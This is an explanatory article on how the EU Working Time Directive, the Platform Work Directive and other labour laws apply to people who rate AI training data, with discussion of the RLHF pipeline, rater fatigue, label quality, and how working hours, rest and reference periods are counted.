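# Working-time limits for the people who rate AI training data: the EU Working Time Directive, fatigue and label quality

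## Who rates AI training data, and why their hours matter

Companies that build AI models pay raters to label, compare or grade material such as text and images, which the companies then use to train or test their models. The industry also calls these people annotators, labellers or AI trainers, and the titles are largely interchangeable. The work ranges from tagging photographs of handbags to grading a chatbot's answers to chemistry questions, and some raters have doctorates.

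Nobody knows how many raters there are. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), by the union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, puts the number behind the large models at "likely tens of thousands". AWU-CWA organises workers at Google's parent company and its contractors. Appen, a single company that sells labelled data, claims a crowd of more than a million, according to an assessment by Fairwork (2025), an Oxford research project that scores employers on labour standards.

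The Working Time Directive is the European Union's general law on working hours. The Council of Ministers adopted the first version in 1993 under a treaty article on health and safety at work. The British government challenged that legal basis in court, arguing that the link to health was too weak, and lost in 1996 on everything except a clause about Sundays. In 2003 the EU's legislators combined the original and its later amendment into Directive 2003/88/EC, the version now in force. They wrote in the preamble that workers' safety and health "should not be subordinated to purely economic considerations". The directive limits the average working week to 48 hours, guarantees daily rest and restricts night work.

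### What raters do

Some raters compare two outputs and judge which is better. Kirn Gill II, who rates search results for Google through the contractor Telus, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that Google runs the same search through two versions of its algorithm and shows the results side by side. Gill ranks them by how well they meet the user's needs and by the quality of the page. When a rater compares two chatbot answers, the record of which one the rater judged better is called a preference label.

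In *I Work in Hollywood*, a first-person account of grading, the writer scores a chatbot's replies to people's private troubles from 1 to 5 and types a justification for each score. Much of the better-paid work now involves rubrics, which are checklists of what a good answer to a particular question must contain. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers for *You Could Be Next* (2026) and found some writing rubrics, some grading other people's rubrics, and some using rubrics to grade chatbots' answers. On one project at Mercor, a company that recruits professionals for this work, writing the question, the ideal answer and the rubric took several hours per task.

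Image labelling is older and faster work. Fairwork interviewed a woman in the Philippines who tags items in thousands of images a day. Reviewing harmful content is often the same job with disturbing material. In AFP's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), a Kenyan labeller describes zooming in on dead people's wounds to outline them. Another Kenyan, Michael Geoffrey Asia, told Koebler (*'AI Is African Intelligence'*, 2026) that he annotated pornography frame by frame for eight consecutive hours a day, then worked a second job.

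Raters include people who tag thousands of images a day and people who spend an afternoon on one rubric. Tiredness probably affects these two groups differently.

### One label's route into a model

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether bleach and vinegar make a good cleaning mixture. The model writes two answers. The first is two sentences long and warns that the mixture gives off chlorine gas. The second is an attractive page of cleaning tips with the warning near the bottom. A rater reads both and picks the first. The developer keeps only the question, the two answers and a record of which one the rater chose.

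The developer pools that record with thousands of others and uses them to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a question and an answer and outputs a number. Training adjusts the reward model until it tends to score the answers raters preferred higher than the ones they passed over. The developer then has the chatbot answer new questions, scores those answers with the reward model, and adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

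In that last step, the reward model scores answers in place of the raters, and nobody reads most of them. A pattern in the raters' choices can therefore carry over to the chatbot. If enough raters at the end of a long day skim both answers and pick the longer one because it looks more thorough, the reward model will give extra points for length.

Developers also use raters to test models. AWU-CWA and TechEquity describe testing before and after release, including red-teaming, in which raters try to provoke a model into false or harmful output. A developer can also have raters compare answers from the old and new versions and count how often they prefer each. A tired rater's mistakes in this role distort the measurement rather than the model, and the developer may release the worse version as a result.

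Most preference labels have no answer key. What a developer can do is give the same pair to several raters and see how often they choose alike, a figure known as agreement. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, who described RLHF for the model InstructGPT in 2022, reported agreement of about 73% among the raters who produced their training data. That is less impressive than it sounds, because two people tossing coins would agree half the time. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

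κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. If raters agree 73% of the time and chance would produce 50%, kappa is 0.46, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa measures only consistency, so two exhausted raters who always pick the longer answer will agree perfectly and can score higher than two rested raters with different tastes.

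### What AI graders have taken over

Software now does some of this judging. Programming was the first field where it did so widely, and there, Dzieza explains, a computer can check whether a piece of code runs and prints what it should. Elsewhere, developers use another AI model as the grader. In 2022 Anthropic published a method in which a model compares answers for harmlessness against a written list of principles, while people still compare answers for helpfulness. Rubrics extend the idea, since a lawyer or a chemist writes the checklist once and an AI grader can then apply it to any number of answers. *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (Advisor Perspectives, 2026) likens the job to designing the bar exam and reports that contractors' rubrics are used both to teach models and to evaluate their responses.

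People still write the rubrics, invent questions that models fail on, review one another's work and do a good deal of plain grading. Dzieza met people doing all of these. Developers do not generally publish how the grading divides between people and software, so any percentage would be a guess. Human and software grading also overlap. One AI trainer told AWU-CWA and TechEquity of rating tasks that were about rating AI tasks. Andrew Lauzon, a rater on Google's models, described an instruction to ask Gemini, Google's own model, about anything unfamiliar and finish in five minutes, when independent research might have taken an hour.

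A mistake caused by fatigue matters more in a rubric than in a preference label, which is only one among thousands, because a mistaken rubric line affects the result every time the grader applies it.

### Hours, night work, quotas and pay

Employees of outsourcing firms come closest to the worker the Directive's drafters had in mind. Fairwork studied Appen's site near Manila, where about 1,400 people processed data in September 2024. They work day and night shifts of up to eight hours, five days a week, and earn about $278 a month. Each worker officially gets an unpaid hour for lunch and 30 minutes of paid break, but team leaders have to approve the paid break. On some projects it also depends on completing eight full hours of "tool time", which counts only time spent submitting tasks and treats anything beyond two minutes of inactivity as idle. One worker said that she and her colleagues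 move each other's mice so that they can go to the toilet. Of the 129 people who answered Fairwork's survey, one in five had struggled to meet their targets and been reprimanded for it. The respondents made up about 9% of the workforce, and Fairwork did not try to make the sample representative.

Fairwork's findings on Sama, an outsourcing firm with centres in Kenya and Uganda, are harsher. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) quotes Fairwork's earlier research on unpaid overtime and "dangerous levels of job strain" there. Fairwork scored Sama 3 out of 10 in its 2025 assessment, though the firm had introduced or promised 22 changes, including new overtime policies.

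Contractors on platforms formally have no shifts. According to the research group SOMO, the platform pays them by the task, and only if the client approves the work. Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan in Medellín, told AFP that she works for five platforms for between 5 and 25 US cents a task. Other raters are professionals who rate data outside the hours of another job. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) puts the top pay in that market at $150 an hour or more.

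Survey figures on weekly hours exist for the United States and Kenya, and both surveys are small. AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers, whom they found through social media and workers' networks. Most were employees, and about a fifth were contractors. The median was 29 paid hours a week at $15 an hour. But 66% spent at least three hours a week at the computer waiting for tasks, 26% spent more than eight, and only 30% got paid for waiting. More than half also had another job. The 29 hours therefore understate many people's total working week, and we can learn little from them about how many would exceed a 48-hour limit. Of all respondents, 69% had to meet an average time per task, and more than half of those said the time was often too short to do the task accurately. Only 1% had a time limit on work with sensitive content.

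WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) draws on 57 responses to a Kenyan survey run with the Data Labelers Association during a wave of layoffs. WageIndicator mentions an "average 45-hour week" but doesn't make clear whether this is the respondents' average or the usual norm. Some men reported 229 paid hours in a month, or roughly 53 a week. Women worked 20 unpaid hours a month on average. In the month before the survey, men earned about $200 from their main platform or employer, and women earned about a sixth less.

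The most striking figures for working hours come from testimony, and from fewer independent witnesses than the headlines suggest. Ephantus Kanyugi, vice-president of the Data Labelers Association, spoke of 20-hour days to AFP in 2025 and again to WageIndicator in 2026. In EDRi's *Artificial intelligence is not as artificial as you might think*, a former labeller called Joan gives the same figure for her busiest days. There is no reason to doubt that such days happen, but nobody seems to have measured how often.

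Dzieza's account of Mercor also relies on testimony, from workers at the other end of the pay scale. One worker recounted several 16-hour days in a row. Others waited all day for tasks that arrived at seven in the evening, and one asked the group chat whether there would be time to sleep. Software called Insightful logged a screenwriter's work to the second. The screenwriter was afraid of losing the job for being slow, so switched the software off and kept working unpaid. A limit that relies on logged hours would miss such work. Mercor told Dzieza that the work is project-based and can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who had expected a full-time job.

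Workers in several countries say quotas affect their schedules. In AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* (2026), moderators say their tasks per hour, accuracy scores and idle time help determine their shifts and bonuses. In Data Workers' Inquiry's *This is Capitalism* (2026), an annotator writing under the name Luciana reports monotony, impossible productivity targets and pay that differs by language among Apple's outsourced workers in Spain.

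In Ireland, an EU member state, staff at Covalen's Dublin offices, who do AI training work for Meta, went on strike in January 2026 over pay, leave and union recognition, SOMO reports. Many remote raters in Europe and the United States get no pay for breaks or meetings and a lower rate for overtime, according to AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*. Nobody appears to have published a survey of raters' weekly hours for any EU member state. There also appears to be no published survey, in Europe or elsewhere, of the share of raters who work at night or how long a typical rater works without a real break.

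### Two reasons for a limit

The Directive limits working time to protect workers' health, because long hours and night work may make people ill. Six in ten of the Kenyan respondents called their work mentally exhausting, and Fairwork heard reports of headaches, blurry vision and back pain in the Philippines. These answers do not show how much working hours contribute to the problems compared with the pace of work, low pay and fear of losing the job.

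A developer may also want to limit hours to protect the quality of its data. Tired raters may make more random mistakes, or they may develop a shared bias, such as favouring longer answers. Averaging many labels largely cancels out random mistakes but not a shared bias. Long hours are only one thing that could spoil a label, however, and a shorter shift would not have fixed the problem that one retail expert described to Dzieza. After managers at Mercor cut her target from eight hours a task to three and a half, she turned to chatbots for help with questions that were supposed to be her own.

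The two reasons for limiting hours, raters' health and label quality, can each apply without the other. A rater on permanent nights might label accurately for years while losing sleep, and the case for a limit would then rest on health alone. A student who compares answers for four unbroken hours on a Saturday probably runs no medical risk that would justify legislation, but the last hour's labels may be worse than the first hour's, and a cap on average weekly hours would not affect that session. The remedies can also differ. A developer who learns that labels become unreliable after the sixth hour can discard those from the seventh and eighth without shortening the shift, which protects the data but leaves the rater just as tired.

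## Deciding which raters the rules cover

The Directive limits a rater's hours if she works inside the EU, she is a "worker" in the sense of EU law, and no exception applies to her. Checking these conditions in that order saves effort, because a rater in Nairobi can be ruled out by location without examining her contract.

### Where the rater works

Whether the rules cover a rater depends on the country the rater works in, not on where the developer has its office or the platform has its servers. The European Union's *Directive 2003/88/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2003) requires each member state to write the limits into its own law, which employers there must follow. If a French company buys labels from a firm in Manila, the Directive doesn't cover the Manila staff.

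Under the Rome I Regulation, the EU's rules on which country's law governs a contract, an employee normally keeps the mandatory protections of the country where she habitually works, even if the contract chooses another country's law. A Californian company that employs a rater in Lisbon therefore has to respect Portuguese working-time limits. Three weeks of rating from Bali wouldn't normally change her habitual workplace.

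### The test of subordination

The Directive does not define "worker", so the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has defined it as someone who, for a certain period, performs services for another person, under that person's direction, in return for pay. Raters clearly perform services for pay, so the dispute is nearly always about direction, which lawyers call subordination.

Judges decide from the facts whether the rules cover a rater, even if the contract calls the rater an independent contractor. In a 2014 case about stand-in musicians in Dutch orchestras, the Court described disguised employment as work in which the supposed contractor follows the employer's direction on the time, place and content of the work, shares none of the employer's commercial risk, and is an integral part of the business while the arrangement lasts.

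The Court's decision closest to platform rating is its order of April 2020 in B v Yodel Delivery Network (C-692/19). B delivered parcels in Britain, only for Yodel, using a private vehicle and phone. Yodel paid a fixed rate per parcel and called its couriers self-employed. Under the contract, B could send a substitute, refuse parcels or cap their number, deliver for competitors, and choose the hours and route within a daily window of 7.30 to 21.00. B nevertheless claimed to be a worker under the Directive.

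The Court answered that a person with all four freedoms is not a worker, provided that the independence isn't fictitious and no relationship of subordination exists. The delivery window didn't change this, because the service itself required one, and neither did Yodel's right to reject an unqualified substitute. The Court left the final decision to the British tribunal but added that B's independence did not appear fictitious.

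Platforms have an interest in copying those four clauses into their terms. Wolters Kluwer's *EU Court of Justice's decision on employment status does not leave platforms off the hook*, a legal blog post, argues that this wouldn't be enough, because the order depends on unusual facts, fits poorly with the Court's earlier case law and has limited value as a precedent. Aloisi (2020) criticises the British tribunal's formalism and wants courts to adapt the existing legal categories to their purpose. The Court, however, treated the answer as clear from its earlier decisions, which is why it ruled by a short order. It therefore seems right to read the order narrowly, as dealing with people who have all four freedoms in practice and leaving open what happens when one is missing.

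A rater in the EU who logs in to a labelling platform when she likes, skips tasks she doesn't want and also works for two of its rivals has three of B's freedoms. She probably lacks the right to send a substitute, since platforms that test individual raters usually forbid account sharing. Lacking that right is unlikely by itself to make her a worker. Detailed guidelines on how to grade an answer are also weak evidence that she is one, because freelance translators get style guides too.

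Her case improves if the platform controls how she works as well as what she delivers. Software that logs her activity to the second, a time limit on each task, and fewer offers after a refusal all point towards subordination. Some of Dzieza's interviewees had to wait for tasks and take them whenever they arrived, which also points towards subordination because it leaves a rater little choice over her hours, whatever her contract says.

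### The exception for people who set their own hours

Even if a court does find that she is a worker, Article 17(1) of the Directive lets member states make exceptions where, because of the nature of the activity, working time is not measured, is not fixed in advance, or can be set by the workers themselves. Its three examples are managing executives and others with autonomous decision-making powers, family workers, and people officiating at religious ceremonies.

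A state that uses this option can lift the rules on daily and weekly rest, breaks, the 48-hour average and the length of night work, but not those on paid annual leave or night workers' free health assessments. Only the state can make the exception, so an employer can't invoke Article 17(1) in a country whose parliament hasn't made it.

The Court reads the exception narrowly. When people worked some fixed hours and chose to do more, Britain once counted only the fixed hours towards the 48-hour limit. In 2006 the Court held that this breached the Directive, because Article 17(1) covers only workers whose entire working time is unmeasured or theirs to decide. In the Hälvä case of 2017, the Court considered relief parents who lived with children in a Finnish children's village for 24 hours at a stretch. They had considerable freedom during the day, and their employer could hardly monitor them.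 But the employer scheduled the 24-hour periods in advance, and the Court found no evidence that the parents could decide how many hours they worked.

An employed rater with a 40-hour contract who may start at noon is therefore still covered by the limits, since she chooses when to work but not how much. The exception could fit a salaried chemist who writes rubrics for a developer, keeps no timesheet and has no required number of hours. It probably matters less than it seems for platform raters, because a rater with enough control over her hours to fall under Article 17(1) is likely to be self-employed already.

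Developers might also try the exception for research and development, which Article 17(3) lists among activities that need continuity of service or production. It fits rating work poorly because chatbot answers can usually be rated the next day. The exception also requires a law or collective agreement and, except in rare cases, equivalent rest later. The 48-hour average limit still applies.

### The presumption of employment on platforms

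A rater who wants a court to recognise her as a worker has difficulty proving her case because the platform holds most of the evidence. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, shifts part of the burden of proof to the platform. The rater first has to show facts that indicate direction and control. The court or authority must then presume an employment relationship unless the platform proves that none exists. The presumption doesn't reclassify anyone automatically, and it covers only the period from 2 December 2026, even for older contracts.

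Labelling platforms can fall under the new law, which applies to businesses that organise paid work by individuals at a client's request, at least partly online, using automated monitoring or decision-making. The preamble mentions microwork platforms and gives tagging as an example of a task. The law does not cover websites that only advertise jobs. It applies wherever the platform is based, as long as the rater works in the EU, and raters who have a contract with an intermediary must get the same protection as those who deal with the platform directly.

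The Platform Work Directive does not limit weekly hours, but it helps a rater establish that she is a worker, and the limits in the Working Time Directive then apply to her. It also restricts how platforms can measure fatigue, because they may not use automated systems to process data on a person's emotional or psychological state or to infer her state of health, even if she is self-employed. Counting how often raters contradict themselves late in a session is probably lawful, but using webcam software to estimate how tired they are looks much riskier.

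Earlier drafts of the Platform Work Directive contained a single presumption of employment for the whole EU. As Wolters Kluwer's *Implementing the Presumption of Employment of the Platform Work Directive* points out, the final text instead requires each member state to create its own, tied to its national concept of employment. Two raters with the same account settings could therefore be classified differently in Milan and Vienna.

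For now the bigger difference is whether a national presumption exists at all. Only four of the 27 member states met the deadline of 2 December 2026 (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers*). They are Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the new rules. A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted only three states that had complied, not including Lithuania, and eight that had not published a draft (2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively"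 (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*).

The delay hurts raters because a directive doesn't by itself impose duties on private companies. In a country that missed the deadline, a rater can't rely on the directive itself in a claim against a platform. She can ask the judge to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as the wording allows, and she may be able to sue the state for her losses, but neither option is much use to someone who earns a few cents a task.

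### The ILO's convention on platform work

The International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for labour standards, adopted the *Convention concerning Decent Work in the Platform Economy* (No. 193) on 12 June 2026. The treaty covers platform workers whatever their employment status, whether they work online or at a fixed location, so it includes self-employed raters. A ratifying country may exclude limited categories of platforms or workers where special problems arise, after consulting employers and workers.

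It has no article on working time or rest. The nearest provisions require states to prevent work-related illness and to let workers leave a situation they reasonably believe puts their life or health in imminent and serious danger. A government could argue that preventing illness requires a cap on hours, but the text does not oblige it to set one. States must also take measures to ensure that platforms classify workers correctly. The terms of engagement should "preferably" follow the law of the country where the person works, unless other rules or agreements provide otherwise.

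The Convention isn't in force. It takes effect twelve months after two countries have registered their ratifications, so it can't do so before June 2027. No country appears to have ratified it by early December 2026, when Simet and Bacciarelli were still urging governments to ratify.

### Limits in Kenya, India and the Philippines

Raters outside the EU depend on national law. The limits below are for adult employees and don't protect genuine freelancers.

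| Country | Normal hours | Overtime | Night work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 52 a week, over six days | Total of 116 hours in any two weeks | Normal week of up to 60 hours; total of 144 in any two weeks |
| India | 8 a day, six days a week, which makes 48 | Double pay and the worker's consent; governments set the caps | No lower cap on hours |
| Philippines | 8 a day, with a rest day after six days, which makes 48 | Extra pay of at least 25%; no general weekly cap | Extra pay of at least 10% between 22.00 and 6.00; no lower cap on hours |

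Kenya's figures come from its general wages order of 1982, and some industries have their own orders. India's come from the Occupational Safety, Health and Working Conditions Code, which took effect in November 2025, though state rules can differ. The Philippine figures come from the Labor Code, whose rules on hours exclude some workers paid by results.

Kenya's order allows longer weeks at night than by day, the reverse of the Directive's approach. With overtime, a Kenyan night worker can lawfully average 72 hours a week. Philippine law makes long hours and night shifts more expensive for employers but does not prohibit them. The eight-hour shifts that Fairwork found at Appen's site comply with these rules even when worked overnight.

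### Putting the limits into a supply contract

An EU buyer can impose the Directive's limits on a foreign supplier by contract. The Directive doesn't require this, but the Kenyan, Indian and Philippine limits are maximums, so a supplier can agree to shorter hours. The contract might require the supplier to keep everyone on the project to an average of no more than 48 hours a week, with at least 11 hours off between shifts. It should also require the supplier to follow the stricter rule wherever local law and the Directive differ. Otherwise a supplier in India might treat the Directive's four-month averaging as permission for long weeks that Indian law restricts.

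Such clauses are common in older industries. The Ethical Trading Initiative's code, which many clothing brands use, limits the normal working week to 48 hours, or 60 with overtime. Compliance has been mixed at best. Apple had a 60-hour weekly limit for its suppliers, but in 2012 the Fair Labor Association found that average hours at three Foxconn factories making Apple products had exceeded it in peak periods.

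A similar clause for raters would have further weaknesses. The supplier makes the promise to the buyer, so a rater can't enforce it unless the contract gives her that right. Audits of logged hours will miss work done off the clock, and the clause won't cover hours worked at a second job with another company. If the supplier pays by the task and the buyer doesn't raise its price, the rater will lose income by working fewer hours. A buyer that is serious about the limit has to budget for it and ask raters about their hours without their managers present.

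Some buyers may have a legal reason to check raters' working hours abroad. Germany's supply chain act, as passed in 2021, requires large companies to watch for breaches of local workplace safety law among their suppliers. Its examples include a lack of measures against excessive physical and mental fatigue from badly organised working hours and breaks. Because this duty is based on local law, it doesn't extend the 48-hour week to raters outside the EU.

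### Four raters

An employee in Madrid grades chatbot answers for an outsourcing firm, on shifts that her manager sets. The Directive covers her because she works in the EU under direction, and Article 17(1) can't apply because her employer fixes and records her hours. The Directive's limits protect her through Spanish law, which is stricter and caps the ordinary week at an average of 40 hours over the year. If she also labels images in the evenings as a genuine freelancer, those hours don't count toward the limits.

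A freelancer in Berlin who rates answers for an American platform works in the EU, so whether the Working Time Directive covers him depends on whether he is a worker. The best guide is a December 2020 ruling by Germany's Federal Labour Court, which held that a man who photographed shop displays and petrol stations for a microtask platform was an employee. He had completed 2,978 tasks in eleven months and had no duty to accept any of them. But the platform gave experienced users better access to work, and the judges held that this system drew him into continuous work on simple tasks with detailed instructions.

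If the Berlin rater takes a few tasks a week from several platforms, he is probably self-employed and has no statutory limit on his hours. If he depends on one platform that ranks him and rewards constant availability, he has a reasonable claim to be an employee, but he would have to make it without the new presumption of employment. DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026) reports that the German government was drafting a law in May. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) reports that the Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, later called for a draft before the deadline. Simet and Bacciarelli still listed Germany among the countries without one on 1 December. If he won, Article 17(1) would probably not remove the limits on his hours, because German law exempts senior executives but not everyone who chooses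 their own hours.

The Directive doesn't cover an employee in Nairobi who labels images for an outsourcing firm, even if the firm's client is a developer in Dublin and every label ends up in an Irish product. Kenyan law limits her normal working week to 52 hours for day work and 60 for night work, unless the developer has negotiated something better. Kenyan law may also apply to foreign clients as well as local employers. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal in Nairobi ruled that content moderators employed by outsourcing firms could pursue their cases against Meta in Kenya.

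A contractor in Ohio writes rubrics for the same Dublin developer through a platform. The Directive doesn't cover her either, and American federal law sets no maximum working hours for adults. It entitles most employees to extra pay after 40 hours a week, but not genuine contractors. The developer could still ask the platform to lock her account after eight hours of work a day. Its lawyers may hesitate, because control over a contractor's schedule is one factor American courts consider when deciding whether she is really an employee. But a daily maximum is much weaker evidence of control than a compulsory shift, because she can still choose when to work within that limit and whether to work at all.

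## Applying the limits on weekly hours, rest and night work

An employer has to count a rater's hours before it can apply the Directive's limits. Counting them is hard because a rater may spend part of her day waiting for tasks, reading new guidelines or taking a test, and many firms don't pay for any of that time.

### What counts as working time

Article 2 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2003/88/EC concerning certain aspects of the organisation of working time* (2003) defines working time as any period in which a worker is working, at the employer's disposal and carrying out her activity or duties. All other time is rest. The Court of Justice allows no category in between, so an hour of waiting must be one or the other. The classification doesn't depend on how hard she works, how much she produces or whether she is paid, so unpaid hours can be working time.

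A firm in Lisbon that adopted Appen's "tool time" measure, which leaves out idle minutes, could not use its figures to check the 48-hour limit. A rater who spends nine hours at the office, including a free hour for lunch, has worked eight hours even if the queue was empty for three of them. The Court established this in cases about doctors on call at hospitals and clinics. Their on-call time counted in full, even if they had a room to sleep in.

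A wait at home counts in full as working time only if the employer's demands limit the worker's freedom to use that time "objectively and very significantly". Otherwise, only the work itself counts. The Court gave national judges this test in two judgments of March 2021, one on a Slovenian transmitter technician who had an hour to return to work when called, and the other on a German firefighter who had 20 minutes to reach the edge of town.

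The European Commission explains how to apply this test in its non-binding 2023 guidance on the Directive. The whole wait normally counts as working time if the worker must resume work within a few minutes, or if calls are frequent and each leads to a fair amount of work. It is less likely to count if the worker can ignore some calls or do another job while waiting. A part-time firefighter in Dublin had both freedoms and drove a taxi between calls, which counted against treating his stand-by as working time.

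An employed rater waiting at home for tasks is therefore probably working the whole time if the firm reassigns any task she hasn't opened within three minutes. If she can leave the task until tomorrow, only the time she spends rating counts. The case is harder if she watches the queue all evening because tasks go to whoever clicks first. Her employer will argue that she chose to watch, and the Court disregards constraints that workers choose for themselves. She can reply that the firm designed the queue, and her argument is much stronger if the firm also gives slow responders less work.

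Waiting time that counts as work can put a rater over the Directive's limit of 48 hours a week on average. An employee in the EU who averages 42 hours of rating and eight hours of such waiting works 50 hours a week, although her task log shows only the 42.

Training that the employer requires is working time too, even outside normal hours and away from the usual workplace, as the Court held in a Romanian case in 2021. A compulsory Saturday course on new grading guidelines therefore counts. It is less clear whether an unpaid entrance test counts, because the person taking it may not be a worker yet.

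### Raters with more than one contract

Some raters have two contracts with the same firm, for example one for labelling and one for checking other people's labels. In another case from 2021 (C-585/19), staff at a Bucharest university worked on funded projects on top of an ordinary eight-hour day, and on some days their total exceeded 13 hours. The Court held that the minimum daily rest applies to all of a worker's contracts with one employer taken together, so splitting a job into two contracts does not allow the firm to set a longer working day.

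The Court had not yet ruled on contracts with different employers when the European Commission published its guidance. The Commission thinks the limits should apply to each worker rather than each contract as far as possible, but national laws differ. According to the European Commission's *Detailed report on the implementation by Member States of Directive 2003/88/EC* (2023), 13 states, including Germany, France and Ireland, add together all of a worker's contracts. Seven, including Spain, Poland and Portugal, apply the limits to each contract separately. The other seven add together only contracts with the same employer.

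A rater with two 30-hour jobs at competing firms is therefore well over the limit in Dublin and within it in Warsaw. Even where the hours from both jobs are counted together, a firm often can't know about the second job unless the rater mentions it. German law makes employers responsible for working out an employee's total hours, and employees there apparently have to tell them about other contracts.

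### The duty to record hours

A Spanish trade union sued Deutsche Bank because the bank did not record its staff's daily working time. In 2019 the Court ruled in the union's favour (C-55/18), holding that member states must require employers to set up "an objective, reliable and accessible system" for measuring each worker's daily hours. Without one, a worker has little chance of proving that her employer broke the limits. States can choose the form of the records and can exempt jobs they have lawfully excluded under Article 17(1), the exception for people who control their own hours.

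The European Commission's *Report on the implementation by Member States of Directive 2003/88/EC* (2023) lists Belgium, Denmark, Cyprus, Malta and Sweden as having no clear general duty to record working hours. Denmark introduced one in July 2024. Germany's working-time statute explicitly requires only overtime to be recorded, but in 2022 the Federal Labour Court found a general duty to record hours in workplace safety law.

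Labelling firms already log more than most employers, but their logs often lack the information needed to check working-time limits. A list of submitted tasks leaves out meetings, guideline reading and waiting. A daily total isn't enough either, because checking an 11-hour rest period requires knowing when the rater stopped and when she started again. Spain has required employers to record both times since 2019. Records of working time are personal data, so a firm that reuses them to study fatigue also has to comply with data-protection law.

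### Daily rest and breaks

Article 3 gives every worker 11 consecutive hours of rest in each 24-hour period. The Directive sets no separate maximum for the working day, but subtracting 11 from 24 leaves 13 hours, including breaks. *Working time* (2004), by Eurofound, the EU's research agency for working conditions, used the same subtraction for countries with no explicit daily maximum.

The rest has to follow the work directly, so that the worker can "relax and dispel the fatigue caused by the performance of his duties", as the Court put it in 2003. Because the 11 hours have to be consecutive, a short task late in the evening can delay the next day's start. If a rater finishes at 19.00 but then does an urgent batch from 22.40 to 23.00, she can't start again until 10.00, or until 11.00 in the seven states that require 12 hours of rest (including Spain, for the private sector). For raters whom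 the Directive covers, this rule also prohibits the runs of 16-hour days that a Mercor worker described to Dzieza.

National law or a collective agreement can relax the rule in some circumstances, including when work is split into separate periods over the day. The Directive's main example is cleaning. Rating might qualify if tasks arrive in a morning batch and an evening batch. The employer would normally still have to give equivalent rest, and the Court requires that rest to follow immediately after the work it makes up for.

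Article 4 entitles workers to a break if their working day is longer than six hours. Collective agreements and national law set its length. The European Commission found legal minimums from 10 minutes in Italy to an hour in Finland, with 30 minutes the most common. The Commission considers that the break has to come after six hours at the latest, and that a very short one would breach the Directive.

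A break also has to be real rest. In 2021 the Court treated the meal breaks of a firefighter at Prague's transport company as working time because he had to be ready to leave within two minutes. A rater's lunch break would probably count as working time for the same reason if the rater had to watch the queue. Because the break is a right, an EU employer also could not make a rater's only break depend on a team leader's approval, as Appen did with paid breaks near Manila.

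The Directive does not limit unbroken sessions of up to six hours. It allows a part-time rater to compare chatbot answers from 9.00 to 15.00 without a break, and a full-time rater in Italy to work for six hours, rest for ten minutes and work for two more. But some states require a break when the working day exceeds a lower threshold, which is four hours in Greece and Slovenia, four and a half in Ireland, and five and a half in the Netherlands.

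The EU's 1990 directive on display screens addresses fatigue during a shift more directly than the Working Time Directive does. It requires employers to plan the day so that breaks or changes of activity periodically interrupt screen work, but it doesn't specify how often. A developer who suspects that labels get worse in the third hour won't find a suitable interval in either law and has to work one out from its own data.

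### Weekly rest and the 48-hour average

Article 5 requires 24 hours of uninterrupted rest in every seven-day period on top of the 11 hours of daily rest, making 35 hours in a row. The Court confirmed in 2017, in the case of a Portuguese casino worker, that the employer can place this rest anywhere within the seven days. If a rater has the first day of one period off and the last day of the next, she can work 12 days in a row. States may also count weekly rest over 14 days, so that one double rest replaces two single ones. A rest of 24 hours may be enough if objective, technical or organisational conditions justify it.

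The rest rules alone permit a very long week. A week has 168 hours. Subtracting 24 hours for the weekly rest and 11 for each of six daily rests gives:

168 − 24 − (6 × 11) = 78

A week can contain six 13-hour days, or 78 hours before deducting breaks. In a state that counts weekly rest over 14 days, one week can contain seven such days, or 91 hours.

Employers can't keep this up for long, because Article 6 limits the average working week to 48 hours, including overtime. They may normally calculate the average over a reference period of up to four months, and most states use four months or 16 or 17 weeks. Over 17 weeks, the limit comes to 17 × 48 = 816 hours. A firm that needs a great many labels before a model's release could schedule eight weeks of 60 hours followed by nine of 37:

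(8 × 60) + (9 × 37) = 480 + 333 = 813

The 60-hour schedule complies with the Directive, with three hours to spare. Six weeks of 78 hours followed by eleven of 31 also comply, for a total of 809 hours. The average also gives little information about when raters produced the labels. In the 60-hour schedule, a rater who works at a constant speed produces 59% of her labels during the long weeks.

Employers cannot use leave to lower a rater's average weekly hours, because the Directive's four weeks of annual leave, and any sick leave, must be left out of the calculation or treated as neutral. If a rater takes two weeks' leave during the 17-week reference period, the limit for the remaining 15 weeks is 720 hours. After eight 60-hour weeks, she could work only about 34 hours in each of the other seven.

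The start date of the reference period also matters. If periods run between fixed dates, a firm could schedule 16 consecutive 60-hour weeks by putting them at the end of one period and the beginning of the next. In a 2019 case about French police officers, the Court allowed fixed periods only if national law also ensures that average hours stay within the limit over any period of the same length that straddles two of them.

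Collective agreements can extend the reference period to up to 12 months. If four weeks of leave are excluded from the average, a rater could then work 60 hours a week for 24 weeks and 36 hours a week for another 24. The European Commission found that Spain appeared to allow 12-month reference periods, and Bulgaria, Germany and Slovenia six-month ones, in more cases than the Directive permits.

French law is stricter and caps any single week at 48 hours, as Eurofound noted in 2004. Luxembourg's law does the same, so the 60-hour schedule would normally be unlawful in both countries. An employer that exceeds the 48-hour average breaks the law even if nobody can show that the extra hours harmed the worker.

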